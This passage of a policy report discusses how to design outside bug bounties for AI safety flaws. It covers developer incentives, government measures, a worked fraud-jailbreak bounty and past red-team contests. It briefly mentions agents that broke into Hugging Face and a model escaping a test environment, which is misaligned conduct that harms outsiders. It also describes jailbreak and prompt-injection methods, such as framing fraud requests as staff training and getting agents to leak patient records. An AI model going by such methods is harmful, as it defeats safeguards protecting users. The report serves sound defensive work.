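The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. For instance, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic might score zero for capability gain because criminals already sell that service cheaply. It would score higher if the model carried out a better attack than the attacker could buy.

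Anthropic had earlier published a draft with partners from Project Glasswing, which gives trusted security specialists access to Anthropic's models for defensive work. Tom's Hardware calls the two drafts strikingly similar but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the forum's.

A common scale would remove one source of argument in a bounty covering several developers, since a host could pay the same amount for the same rating regardless of who made the model. But the draft covers only cyberattacks, and the forum advises against relying on it yet. Its baseline also changes as publicly available tools improve, though a host could keep using the baseline from the day the bounty opens.

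### Little evidence from other associations

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions to copyright law's ban on breaking technical locks. In the 2024 review, Klyman and colleagues supported an exemption to give legal protection to researchers studying the safety and trustworthiness of AI, as did Senator Mark Warner and the computer crime section of the US Department of Justice. The Copyright Office recommended against it that October, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

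Klyman and colleagues had themselves warned that an exemption wouldn't be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the anti-hacking law. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how any association would respond to a bounty. A trade body could oppose a general right to break technical locks and still support a contest its members had agreed to.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. The Frontier Model Forum lists four public comments on policy up to September 2025, all responding to American initiatives rather than the EU code. That fits its stated aim of informing policymakers without lobbying them, but the list would not show what its members told European officials separately.

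### Two companies deciding whether to join

Suppose two rival companies are each deciding whether to join an outside bounty. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each gains 2 if both join, because both get safer products and neither looks worse than the other. If neither joins, both get 0. If only one joins, it loses 1 through bad publicity while its rival gains 1 from customers who switch.

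| | Company B joins | Company B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A joins** | 2 for each | −1 for A, 1 for B |
| **Company A stays out** | 1 for A, −1 for B | 0 for each |

A does better by joining if it expects B to join (2 rather than 1), and by staying out if it expects B to stay out (0 rather than −1). Joining together and staying out together are both stable, because neither company would gain by changing its choice alone, so both could want the bounty and still never get one.

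A's decision depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B joining. On average, joining is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and staying out is worth *p*, so joining is better only if *p* is more than one half.

This gets harder with more companies. Suppose each of the forum's six members gains 2 if all six join, a company that joins an incomplete scheme loses 1, and a company that stays out gains 1 only if the other five join. Each company then does better by joining only if it believes there is a better than even chance that all five others will join. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to join, each has to be about 87% likely to do so, because 0.87 to the fifth power is roughly one half.

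The companies can solve this problem by signing an agreement that takes effect only when all of them have signed, so none risks joining alone. Alternatively, a charity could promise slightly more than 1 to any company that joins when its rival doesn't. Joining is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both should join, and the charity never has to pay.

Now suppose a company that stays out gains 3 when its rival joins, perhaps because its sales staff can show customers a published list of the rival's flaws. If B joins, A gets 2 by joining and 3 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets −1 by joining and 0 by staying out. Staying out is always better for A, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 0 when they could each have had 2 by joining.

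Each company would still prefer to stay out even if both announced their decisions at the same time. An agreement that takes effect only when both sign might get them to sign, but each would then gain 1 by leaving or quietly withholding cooperation. The agreement would need to penalise either action by more than 1. Alternatively, a funder could pay each company slightly more than 1 for joining, or a government could require both to take part.

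A host may also be able to use its rules to change companies' incentives to join. It could publish combined results instead of each company's own, at least until the companies have fixed the flaws, which would give rivals' sales staff less to use. It could also announce that it will test the public models of companies that refuse to join. This would make staying out less attractive but might damage the trust that a co-designed scheme depends on.

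Nobody has measured which set of numbers is more accurate. The forum's sharing agreement suggests that companies will reveal weaknesses to each other when all of them sign and the findings stay private. Two members may now go further. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* relays a report that the two companies are discussing a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Each would get access through the other's API, the interface software uses to reach a model, and neither could keep the other's data.

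That is much closer to simultaneous commitment than to a bounty, since the testers would be the companies' own staff. It is also only a negotiation, but it is some evidence that AI companies might let a competitor look for their flaws.

### What governments have asked for

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities." The text listed bounties, contests and prizes as ways to do this, but a company could also add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Signatories can therefore keep the pledge without joining a programme that someone else runs. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues complained that few signatories had kept it. Several have expanded their bounties since then.

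In the defence act for the 2024 financial year, Congress went a little further and gave the US Defense Department 180 days to develop a bug bounty for the foundational AI models it was adopting. That bounty covered only security vulnerabilities, so Klyman and colleagues proposed in June 2024 that Congress extend it to unsafe model behaviour.

The draft is less demanding than it first appears. The department "shall expand" the programme if funding is available, but "may carry out" the expanded version, which leaves running it optional. The department's contracts with AI companies should allow models to take part in the bounty where appropriate, but it could still adopt a model that had never been through it. The proposal would mainly give the department some bargaining power as a customer, so a developer that doesn't sell to the department could ignore it.

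Klyman and colleagues also report that multiple companies said they wouldn't change their policies on outside research until the government forced them to. This account is second-hand, names no companies, and comes from people campaigning for new rules. It concerns protection for researchers rather than bounties.

### Liability protection in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes offering AI developers legal protection in return for oversight. A government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose one of these bodies or stay out altogether. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or loss) when a customer misuses their model to harm someone else.

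Ball argues that courts would struggle to decide which misuses of a general-purpose intelligence a developer should have foreseen. He compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used a phone. He also points out that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

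The comparison with telephones is weaker for the flaws that a safety bounty finds. A telephone company doesn't normally promise to screen calls for fraud, but AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests and advertise these safeguards, so a victim could reasonably complain that one failed. Liability also gives developers a reason to look for such failures, and a certifier would have to be strict enough to replace that incentive. Ball recognises that certifiers might compete by being lenient and says his proposal includes protections against this.

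His list of possible safeguards includes robustness against jailbreaks and prompt injection, but not bounties. A certifier could still decide that a developer must join an approved outside bounty to meet the standard. That would reward companies for joining and reduce one of their costs. In the previous section's invented example, expected legal claims cost the company $200,000. Removing that entire cost would turn a loss of $120,000 into a gain of $80,000, before the cost of certification. If only half the claims concerned misuse by customers, the company would still lose $20,000.

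Even with the protection he proposes, Ball says a developer should probably remain liable if its model escaped from a test environment and started defrauding people. The same reasoning would seem to apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because no customer had misused them.

### Laws and pledges of 2025 and 2026

More recent measures focus on evaluation by chosen experts. Under the EU code, companies are expected to provide appropriate access for third-party evaluations, which they can arrange with a single testing firm. The American framework that Stanciuc reported in August 2026 provides for voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. The state bills that Disclose.io reviewed lack even a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research.

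In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving independent evaluators the same access to AI companies' systems that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's move, according to Mint, and backed an industry-wide body for safety standards and a formal process for telling the government about serious incidents. These evaluators could see far more than any bounty hunter. They could also check how a company responds to a flaw, which outsiders can rarely do now. But a few evaluators can't replace thousands of people trying things that nobody inside the company had considered.

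| Measure | What it requires | Does it reach bounties? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Signatories promise to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Yes, but a company's own programme is enough |
| US defence act for 2024 | The Defense Department must develop a bounty for AI models it adopts | Yes, for security vulnerabilities only |
| Klyman and colleagues' proposal, June 2024 | The department would add unsafe behaviour, and contracts would allow participation | Yes, for models the department adopts |
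| Ball's proposal, 2025 | Nothing for companies that stay out; certification for those that want liability protection | Only if a certifier asks for one |
| EU code's access standard | Developers give outside evaluators appropriate access | No, it concerns evaluations |
| US framework on hacking tests, August 2026 | Nothing compulsory | No, it concerns capability tests |
| Pledges on independent evaluators, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic give evaluators access similar to employees' | No |

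None of these measures requires a developer to join a bounty that somebody else runs. The Defense Department's programme comes closest, because the department rather than the developer would host it.

### Rules that could put companies off

A badly drafted reporting law could make developers less willing to join. If a law required companies to tell a regulator about every serious flaw they knew of, a company in an outside bounty programme would have to file more reports than a rival that hadn't looked, because it would know of more flaws. The public might then conclude that its product was more dangerous, even though the company had been more careful.

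The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar problem with information sharing, arguing that a company will rationally share less if taking part exposes it to reporting duties. It wants compulsory reports for incidents that meet a defined threshold, and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. The Forum's members would benefit from lighter duties, but its argument about incentives is still sound.

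A legislature could avoid most of this by separating flaws from incidents. A company would still have to report actual harm quickly. When a bounty hunter found a flaw that hadn't hurt anyone, the company could have an agreed period to repair it before the regulator published anything. If it missed the deadline without a good reason, it would lose that protection. Meserole also asked for clarity about when the government might have to publish information that companies provide voluntarily, and the same law could settle that.

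## How would a bounty designed jointly with developers work?

No law requires developers to join an outside bounty, so a host has to persuade them. In his Rethink Priorities report, Levermore advised hosts to ask first, because an uninvited bounty could "break trust and ties" with the leading developers. He advised going ahead alone only if a developer refuses for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns.

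Asking first also gives the host a chance to secure a safe harbour. Levermore hoped that a joint programme would help companies learn from each other and put pressure on any whose safety practices were falling behind.

He gave this advice about a bounty on publicly available models, the only one of his three designs that could start without the developer. He cites no case of an uninvited bounty damaging relations, so the advice is based on a sensible guess about how companies would react.

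The exception is hard to apply because Levermore doesn't define a reasonable safety concern. A developer has one if it refuses because hunters would run a hacking agent on their own computers, but not if it only fears embarrassment. A developer might also object that publication would spread dangerous techniques, and whether that is reasonable depends on what the host plans to publish. A host that wants to go ahead will be tempted to call any refusal unreasonable, so it would do better to let an outside expert decide.

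### Later proposals to involve developers

The closest later proposal is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Under this proposal, an independent clearinghouse would accept jailbreak reports all year and grade them against a rubric "built with input from all frontier labs". The clearinghouse would tell every affected developer at the same time, give them a limited period to fix the problem, and then help the researcher publish. Participating developers would fund the rewards.

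Barton-Cooper has tried reporting a problem without a jointly designed bounty. In October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR AI, tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release, so he knows how companies respond to outsiders but also has working relationships with them.

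Other proposals give developers a smaller part, or a part in something other than a bounty:

- MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes a scheme from more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre. AI companies would support it and give outsiders permission to probe their models.
- RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, drafted a framework for giving outside evaluators secure access to models. Staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops that produced it, so this is a real case of joint design, but for evaluations.
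- HackerOne (2026) urged the British government to encourage bounties for harmful behaviour as well as security faults, and asked developers to work with researchers when they set up reporting channels.

None of these proposals makes the Frontier Model Forum a partner in designing a bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend it as a channel for developers to share jailbreak data, and ask for figures on how much developers use it.

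### Levermore's three designs

Levermore describes three programmes. In order of preference, they are a bounty in which an outside body pays for demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, an open contest that a developer runs and a panel judges, and a week in which vetted people test a developer's private systems.

| | Capability thresholds | Developer's contest | Vetted testers |
|---|---|---|---|
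| Host | An evaluation organisation, a new body or a bounty platform | The developer, perhaps with a bounty platform | The developer, with a third party that recruits and vets testers |
| Access | Public models, open to anyone | Public models, open to anyone | Internal models, for about 20 people over one week |
| What wins | A dangerous capability that the developer's existing testers have not shown | A flaw that a panel thinks worth fixing, or behaviour the developer tried to prevent | Broad criteria, with a panel to judge |
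| Prizes | $1,000 to $1 million | $100 to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Disclosure | The host publishes whatever it considers safe | The developer publishes examples without the dangerous details | Coordinated disclosure, or none |
| Budget, without salaries | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| Staff time stated | 4 months | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| Staff time from the components | 3 + 1 = 4 months | 2 weeks + 2 weeks = about 1 month | 4 + 1 = 5 months, plus one person for an unstated period |

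The budget for 20 vetted testers is $260,000. Travel, lodging and other costs come to $3,000 per tester, or $60,000 in total, and prizes averaging $10,000 each add $200,000.

The $500,000 for capability thresholds is less certain, because it is what Levermore expects the host to pay out, and he expects nobody to win the top prize of $1 million. A single top prize would cost twice the budget, so the host would need a donor willing to guarantee the difference. The $1 million is also a rough figure. Levermore took $10 million, the low end of another researcher's suggested prize for alignment research, and divided it by ten because he thought demonstrating a capability was less valuable.

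The parts of his staff estimates don't quite add up to his totals. For the developer's contest, he allows two weeks for publicity and setup and two weeks for writing the criteria and judging entries, which is about half a month less than his total. For the vetted programme, he allows four months for recruitment and background checks and one month for developing the test criteria, which is already a month more than his total. He also includes someone to work with the testers but doesn't say for how long. A month of that work would bring the sum to six months. His overall range of one to six months fits the parts better than the totals.

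A bigger problem is that the staff time for capability thresholds covers writing the criteria, publicity and setting up a way to submit reports, but not reading the reports. Levermore estimates that bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 in prizes. At that rate, $500,000 would attract 10,000 people. If they sent in reports as often as the Pentagon's hackers did, the host would receive about 8,400. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 2,100 hours, or more than a year's work for one person. This estimate is probably too high, since demanding criteria would put many people off and many registered hunters never submit anything, but a host should still budget for triage.

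### Agreeing a price before the work starts

Levermore presents Gleave's idea of agreeing a price in advance as a variant of the developer's contest. For example, a hunter might propose to show that a model flatters users more or less depending on their apparent gender. The organisers would review the method and the reason for the test before naming a price.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a similar scheme in 2024, a bounty for new evaluations. AISI staff first reviewed the designs. Applicants who reached the second stage got £2,000 for computing costs, then full payment if their finished work met the criteria. AISI kept discretion over the final amount, so applicants still carried some of the risk that Gleave wanted to remove.

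A developer should like the predictable cost. But a developer who reads a good proposal also learns where to look, and could fix the flaw before the hunter has demonstrated it. The host could avoid this problem by keeping proposals from the developer until the hunter has finished, or by testing against a copy of the model that stays unchanged.

### One pool for several developers

Levermore outlined a shared programme that would give bounty hunters one set of rules for several companies' models, and possibly a single interface. Its coordinator could also check whether a flaw in one model affects the others.

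How the companies divide the cost affects how they behave. Suppose each pays $10,000 for every valid flaw in its own model. A company then saves $10,000 whenever it persuades the judges to reject a report. If all the companies instead pay a fixed amount before launch, and unspent money goes towards the next round, getting a report rejected saves them nothing. However, companies whose models have few flaws then subsidise those whose models have many. They may accept this in a small trial, but probably not in a permanent scheme with large prizes.

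Competition law complicates any pooled bounty. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* criticises the lack of cooperation among American AI companies to stop others from copying their models' capabilities, despite their common interest in doing so.

The Frontier Model Forum has already done some of the legal work by designing its information-sharing agreement to comply with antitrust law and protect intellectual property. Members can use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents. A pool could copy that rule, letting a company use a report about a rival's model to repair its own but not to win the rival's customers. Companies could still use published findings in their sales pitches.

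### A government as host

Levermore thought a government host might make the results more credible and help the state build expertise. Basilowski (2024) developed this idea in *How Governments Can Leverage AI Safety Bounties*, applying most of Levermore's design variables to a government-run programme. She sees bounties as an addition to formal audits, partly because people can contribute without slow official procedures or a visa. A government host would have to avoid reintroducing those procedures.

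Governments can get unusual access to developers' systems. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and internal monitoring tools during tests related to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. But that access went to AISI's own researchers, and a developer may trust a few officials with an unguarded model yet refuse to give it to bounty hunters those officials recruit.

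A government can also act on what it learns. In June 2026, American officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, days after Anthropic released it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that because Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public entirely. The company called the flaw a potential narrow jailbreak and said it had received only verbal evidence.

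After that episode, a developer could reasonably hesitate before letting a government collect jailbreaks of its models. CNAS proposes a more predictable process, in which two federal bodies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, rate its severity and match the response to the risk. They would also meet developers every month. CNAS doesn't propose paying hunters, but a government-hosted bounty would need a process like this, and developers would want it in writing. Another starting point is the coordinator described in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities and guide early sharing among developers, government agencies and other companies.

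The Fable 5 episode also seems to have made Anthropic more open. The company set up a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks. This appears to be the channel that El lado del mal described as a bounty, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it doesn't pay. Anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. A host can point to these terms when another developer says such openness is impossible.

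### The UK principles

In 2025 AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave advice on bounties for "safeguard bypasses", meaning ways around the protections on an AI system. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the post's principles came partly from AISI's experience of helping with and judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, an outside contest on AI agents.

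Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main advice. A programme should have a clear scope, so participants know what counts as success. Before opening it, the developer should review its own safeguards and deal with any weaknesses. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. The agencies also want developers to have good basic security and disclosure procedures first, or they may mishandle the reports.

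They warn that triage can be expensive and that a bounty doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave some of the hardest questions open, including how to rate severity without knowing where someone will use a model, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' systems.

Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes the agencies as saying that open programmes bring more varied reports while "invite-only programs make it easier to manage risks". The agencies suggest that a programme open to everyone, with extra access for trusted testers, may work best. Parsons is an executive at Intigriti, a bounty platform, but he is only reporting their view here.

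The principles work well as preparation for a joint scheme, because a developer that has already fixed the easy flaws will receive fewer reports and have less to fear from publication. But the principles, as reported, don't cover how an outside host should settle a dispute with the developer, so the contract has to.

### A worked example: first meeting to launch

Suppose a non-profit wants to pay people who find ways to get chatbots to help with fraud, and invites three developers to join. The terms and figures below are invented. Fraud is a sensible first subject because developers generally forbid it, OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties focus on biology and hacking, and a leaked technique for getting help with fraud would do less damage than one for getting help with building weapons.

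At the first meeting, the host presents a written draft and asks for comments within six weeks. It invites safety engineers and lawyers as well as policy staff, because the engineers and lawyers will have to carry out the terms. The joint agreement takes effect only when all three companies sign, so none has to worry about joining alone. Because this gives each company a veto over the joint agreement, the host should keep the right to proceed in another form, either with the companies that agree or, under Levermore's exception, on public models without partners.

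The scope covers written answers that give practical help with fraud. It excludes agents, security faults and ordinary factual errors, which limits the number of reports and removes the risk of a test breaking into a network. Before launch, each developer has four weeks to repair weaknesses it already knows about, as the UK agencies advise. It then gives the host a sealed list of any that remain. The developer can reject reports of flaws on its list, so it doesn't have to pay for those, but it can't claim afterwards to have known about others. The host should refuse to extend the four weeks indefinitely, or to remove a product from the scope once embarrassing reports start to arrive.

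**Access** is free for anyone who passes an identity check. Hunters use the same model and safeguards as customers, so they can learn no more about trade secrets than a customer could. Each developer keeps that version unchanged for the twelve weeks of the bounty but can fix its public product at any time. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends subsidised access and stable versions for researchers.

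The most successful hunters can apply for more access, such as to the scores a safety filter gives their prompts. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends giving testers only the access their work requires (the principle of least privilege). The host shouldn't let a developer choose the hunters or supply a specially protected model.

All three companies adopt HackerOne's **safe harbour** statement, because its protection applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, 2026). They also agree not to suspend registered accounts for tests within the scope. Companies may worry that criminals will register as cover, so they can suspend an account at once if they see suspicious activity other than those tests. The company must then tell the host, and an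 independent reviewer decides within three working days whether to restore the account, so that the developer doesn't have the only say on whether the hunter acted in good faith.

The **question set** contains 20 requests for help with fraud, which the host draws at random from a pool of 40 on launch day. Developers see the categories and ten practice requests beforehand, which lets them object to requests that a bank's fraud department might legitimately make. They don't see the pool of 40, so they can't train their models to refuse just those requests.

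The rules also have to cover attacks that work only some of the time. When a report arrives, the host's software runs the hunter's prompt 60 times on each request, and a request counts if at least one answer gives real help. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of passing on any one request, while one that works once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 6% chance. The developer is therefore unlikely to pay for flukes, and the host doesn't have to accept a rule that an attack must work half the time.

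### A worked example: judging to publication

Five judges read the reports that pass. The developers nominate two, the host nominates two, and those four choose a chair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate the severity of flaws in their own models. A host that wants attention for its programme may be tempted to overstate it, so developers have a fair reason to want some say. The judges see answers without company names. Engineers from the developer can explain how a system works, but they don't vote, and the host should never let the developers' nominees form a majority.

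To fund the bounty, each developer contributes $20,000 before launch and a charity adds $90,000. Each company therefore knows its maximum cost from the start.

| Award | Price | Money set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that works on at least 12 of the 20 requests | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Attack that works on 1 to 11 requests | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Flaws outside the question set, and bonuses for attacks that affect other developers | Up to $5,000 | $30,000 |

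Some bounties already publish their prices. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, for a bounty on generative AI models and apps, lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its parameters. In the worked scheme, the host pays within two weeks of the judges' decision. The host shouldn't agree to wait for a repair, because hunters would lose money through a delay they can't control. It also shouldn't require hunters to stay silent permanently in order to be paid.

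Suppose a hunter finds that when the requests are presented as staff training, company A's chatbot helps with 14 of them and company B's helps with 13. The judges award the hunter $10,000, plus a $2,000 bonus because the method also works on the second company's chatbot. The host tells both companies on the same day, and the **repair deadline** is 90 days later.

Company A updates its filter in three weeks. Company B says it has to retrain its model. It explains why in writing, adds a temporary protection, and gets the single 45-day extension available. The host keeps the technique private until B has finished or day 135 arrives, so that A's quick repair doesn't expose B's customers. Meanwhile, the hunter can tell governments and other affected developers about the technique, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to allow.

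The host shouldn't offer a second extension. If B misses the final date, the host says publicly that a serious flaw remains, without publishing the prompt. B might find that unfair, but it would have had four and a half months to fix the flaw.

Hunters and developers can both **appeal** within two weeks to an expert who wasn't on the panel. This protects developers from exaggerated severity ratings and hunters from mistaken rejections. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let a developer that grades reports itself overrule the expert if its leadership signs off and the published statistics include the decision. There is less reason to allow this when the judges are independent, and a developer that loses can instead publish its reply beside the finding.

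The **exit terms** let a company leave with 30 days' notice. Any party can pause testing immediately if hunters produce something unexpectedly dangerous or harm an outsider, which should reassure companies after the incidents of July 2026. Leaving doesn't cancel prizes already earned, protection for work already done, or the host's right to publish. Without those conditions, a company could look at its results and leave before anyone else saw them.

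The host publishes combined figures when the bounty closes and each company's results after the last repair deadline. If signing takes two weeks, the bounty opens in week 13 and closes in week 24. If the judges then take two weeks and there is a full extension, the final report could appear around week 46, a little under a year after the process begins.

The final report gives the number of valid flaws, their severity and the time each company took to repair them. It also includes examples of accepted and rejected reports with reasons, as *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends. Developers have ten working days to correct mistakes and identify details that would help criminals. Developers also worry about lawsuits, so the host tells them in advance which records it will keep and, where the law allows, warns them if a court asks for any, though it can't promise to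 destroy evidence.

The host shouldn't give developers the right to approve the report. Levermore wanted judges to publish submissions by default and explain publicly whenever they considered one too dangerous to publish. He also wanted the disclosure policy settled before launch, because he expected companies to find reasons to keep the results private once they had seen them.

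## What happened when developers took part in outside challenges?

The contests below are the closest real tests of the invented fraud bounty, though none used all its terms, because in most of them hundreds or thousands of people attacked several companies' models for prizes that the companies did not award alone. There are fairly good records of the flaws participants found, but not of the repairs.

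Twitter set the terms of its 2021 bias bounty alone, which makes it a useful comparison. It gave entrants the code of its image-cropping tool and one week to find harms in it. Four judges scored the entries, and five winners shared $7,000, as Kucenko and colleagues report. Entrants could publish their findings after a set time without Twitter's approval, which is more generous than the terms of the private jailbreak bounties developers run today.

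Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, so outsiders couldn't see how the judges applied the scoring rules. Those rules also gave more points to harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League objected that this discouraged entrants from looking for harms to smaller groups, such as trans people. Twitter has not run another public bias bounty.

### Eight developers at DEF CON, 2023

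In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked language models over two and a half days at DEF CON in Las Vegas. AI Village, which runs its own programme at the conference, organised the event with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Participants tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

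*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the contest to a high-profile partnership with the White House. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, published on the White House website, Mislove (2023) wrote that leading companies had provided their models.

AI Village's announcement, which Robust Intelligence (2023) quotes, lists six of the eight companies and omits Meta and Cohere. Those two may have joined later, or the list may have been incomplete.

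*Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides from the organisers, lists 21 tasks, each linked to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. For example, participants tried to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, do a sum wrong, claim to be human or invent a US law. They held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 for grading. The graders accepted 2,702, or about one for every six or seven conversations. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but the counts give 42.3%. Both figures could be right if the graders had not yet reached about 430 submissions.

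The three top scorers each won a $4,500 graphics processor donated by NVIDIA. Participants clearly preferred tasks with an obvious end point. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while only 191 dealt with overcorrection, in which a model treats similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently. A host that cares about subtle harms will probably have to pay participants more to find them.

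Companies risked fairly little embarrassment because the organisers reported acceptance by task in these statistics. Readers could see which kinds of attack worked but not whose model had failed most often. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers also shared data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus.

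A fuller report followed in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its executive summary. Staff from Cohere and Google helped write the report, and the organisers showed it to company, government and civil-society partners before publication. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, the report did not claim to settle how common such failures are. Its data came from people who were trying to cause them, so it could hardly have established their frequency.

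The slides mention no repairs or deadline for making them. They define an accepted submission only as one deemed successful, and describe no way to dispute a rejection. But it would be a little unfair to judge the event on repairs alone. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation as worth organising partly because it makes people more aware of how these systems fail. The 2023 event did well on that measure, with about 2,500 people queuing before the doors opened.

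### One developer at DEF CON, 2024

The 2024 event tested only one model, the Allen Institute's OLMo, and CSET described it as "less flashy and more procedural". None of the eight developers from 2023 entered a model, although Google lent laptops. McGregor and colleagues don't mention any invitations to the other developers, so the organisers may have chosen to test only one model.

The organisers planned everything in three months, about the same time as is set aside before launch in the hypothetical fraud bounty. The Allen Institute was more deeply involved than any other developer in these contests. It supplied the model, its documentation and judges, who sat in the room for two days with colleagues from its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes.

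The institute also risked unusually little. OLMo was already one of the most open language models, so hackers could not expose many secrets. Its model card for the event contained deliberately "lofty and unachievable" claims, which gave participants something to disprove. A company that sells its model would be unlikely to agree to publish such claims.

Judges assessed whether the flaw in each report mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. They started with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed. They sent most reports back after the first check, and the most common reason was that a report showed only a single failure.

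The organisers handled disputes through conversation instead of a formal appeal. Volunteers acted as ombudspeople, taking the hackers' side in discussions with the panel and helping them improve their reports. McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without this face-to-face help. That is a problem for anyone planning an online bounty, because a few judges can't talk individually with thousands of people.

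The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. One security engineer earned $2,350, almost a third of the payout. That included two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and the remaining $350 implies seven of the $50 awards for single prompts. McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports were accepted in total.

The only completed repair was to the model card. McGregor and colleagues set no date for the other repairs and agreed no deadline with the hackers. They considered it an open question what a developer should disclose and when, and which flaws it has to fix.

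### Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025

Gray Swan, an AI security company that sells its services to developers, ran a much bigger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. AISI was the main sponsor. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 simulated situations, such as getting a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. The agents' tools were simulated too, so a successful attack couldn't harm anyone outside the contest.

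OpenAI was a co-sponsor when Gray Swan announced its Agent Red-Teaming Challenge with a little over $130,000 in prizes. According to Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*, those two companies joined after the contest had started, and their money helped raise the prize pool to about $170,000. The US AI Safety Institute became a co-judge on 2 April, four days before the contest ended.

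*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 contest participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every situation at least some of the time. Prompt injection had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. These two rates are useful only for comparison with each other, because they must use a different denominator from the contest's overall rates, which never exceeded 6.5% for any model.

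The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. Several had not yet been released, which is good evidence that their developers cooperated, since outsiders normally can't test a company's unreleased models without its help. Released models are weaker evidence. For example, anyone can download Meta's Llama models, so their inclusion doesn't show that Meta agreed to take part.

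Some developers also asked that their models not be named. During the contest, participants saw only code names such as Polaris and Vega. Gray Swan (2025) identified 15 of the 22 models afterwards and kept the other seven anonymous "upon lab request". Google's and Amazon's models must have been among the seven, because neither company's name appears with the 15. All seven finished between 9th and 18th, so the companies were not simply hiding the worst results. By July, Zou and colleagues had named three Gemini models in their analysis of the attacks, so at least some of the secrecy seems to have been temporary.

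An automated judge, which AISI had helped to calibrate, made the first decision on each attack. AISI staff handled every appeal that needed a person, so neither the developers nor Gray Swan ruled on disputes. Gray Swan's summary doesn't give the number of appeals or how many succeeded, so it is hard to tell how often the automated judge was wrong.

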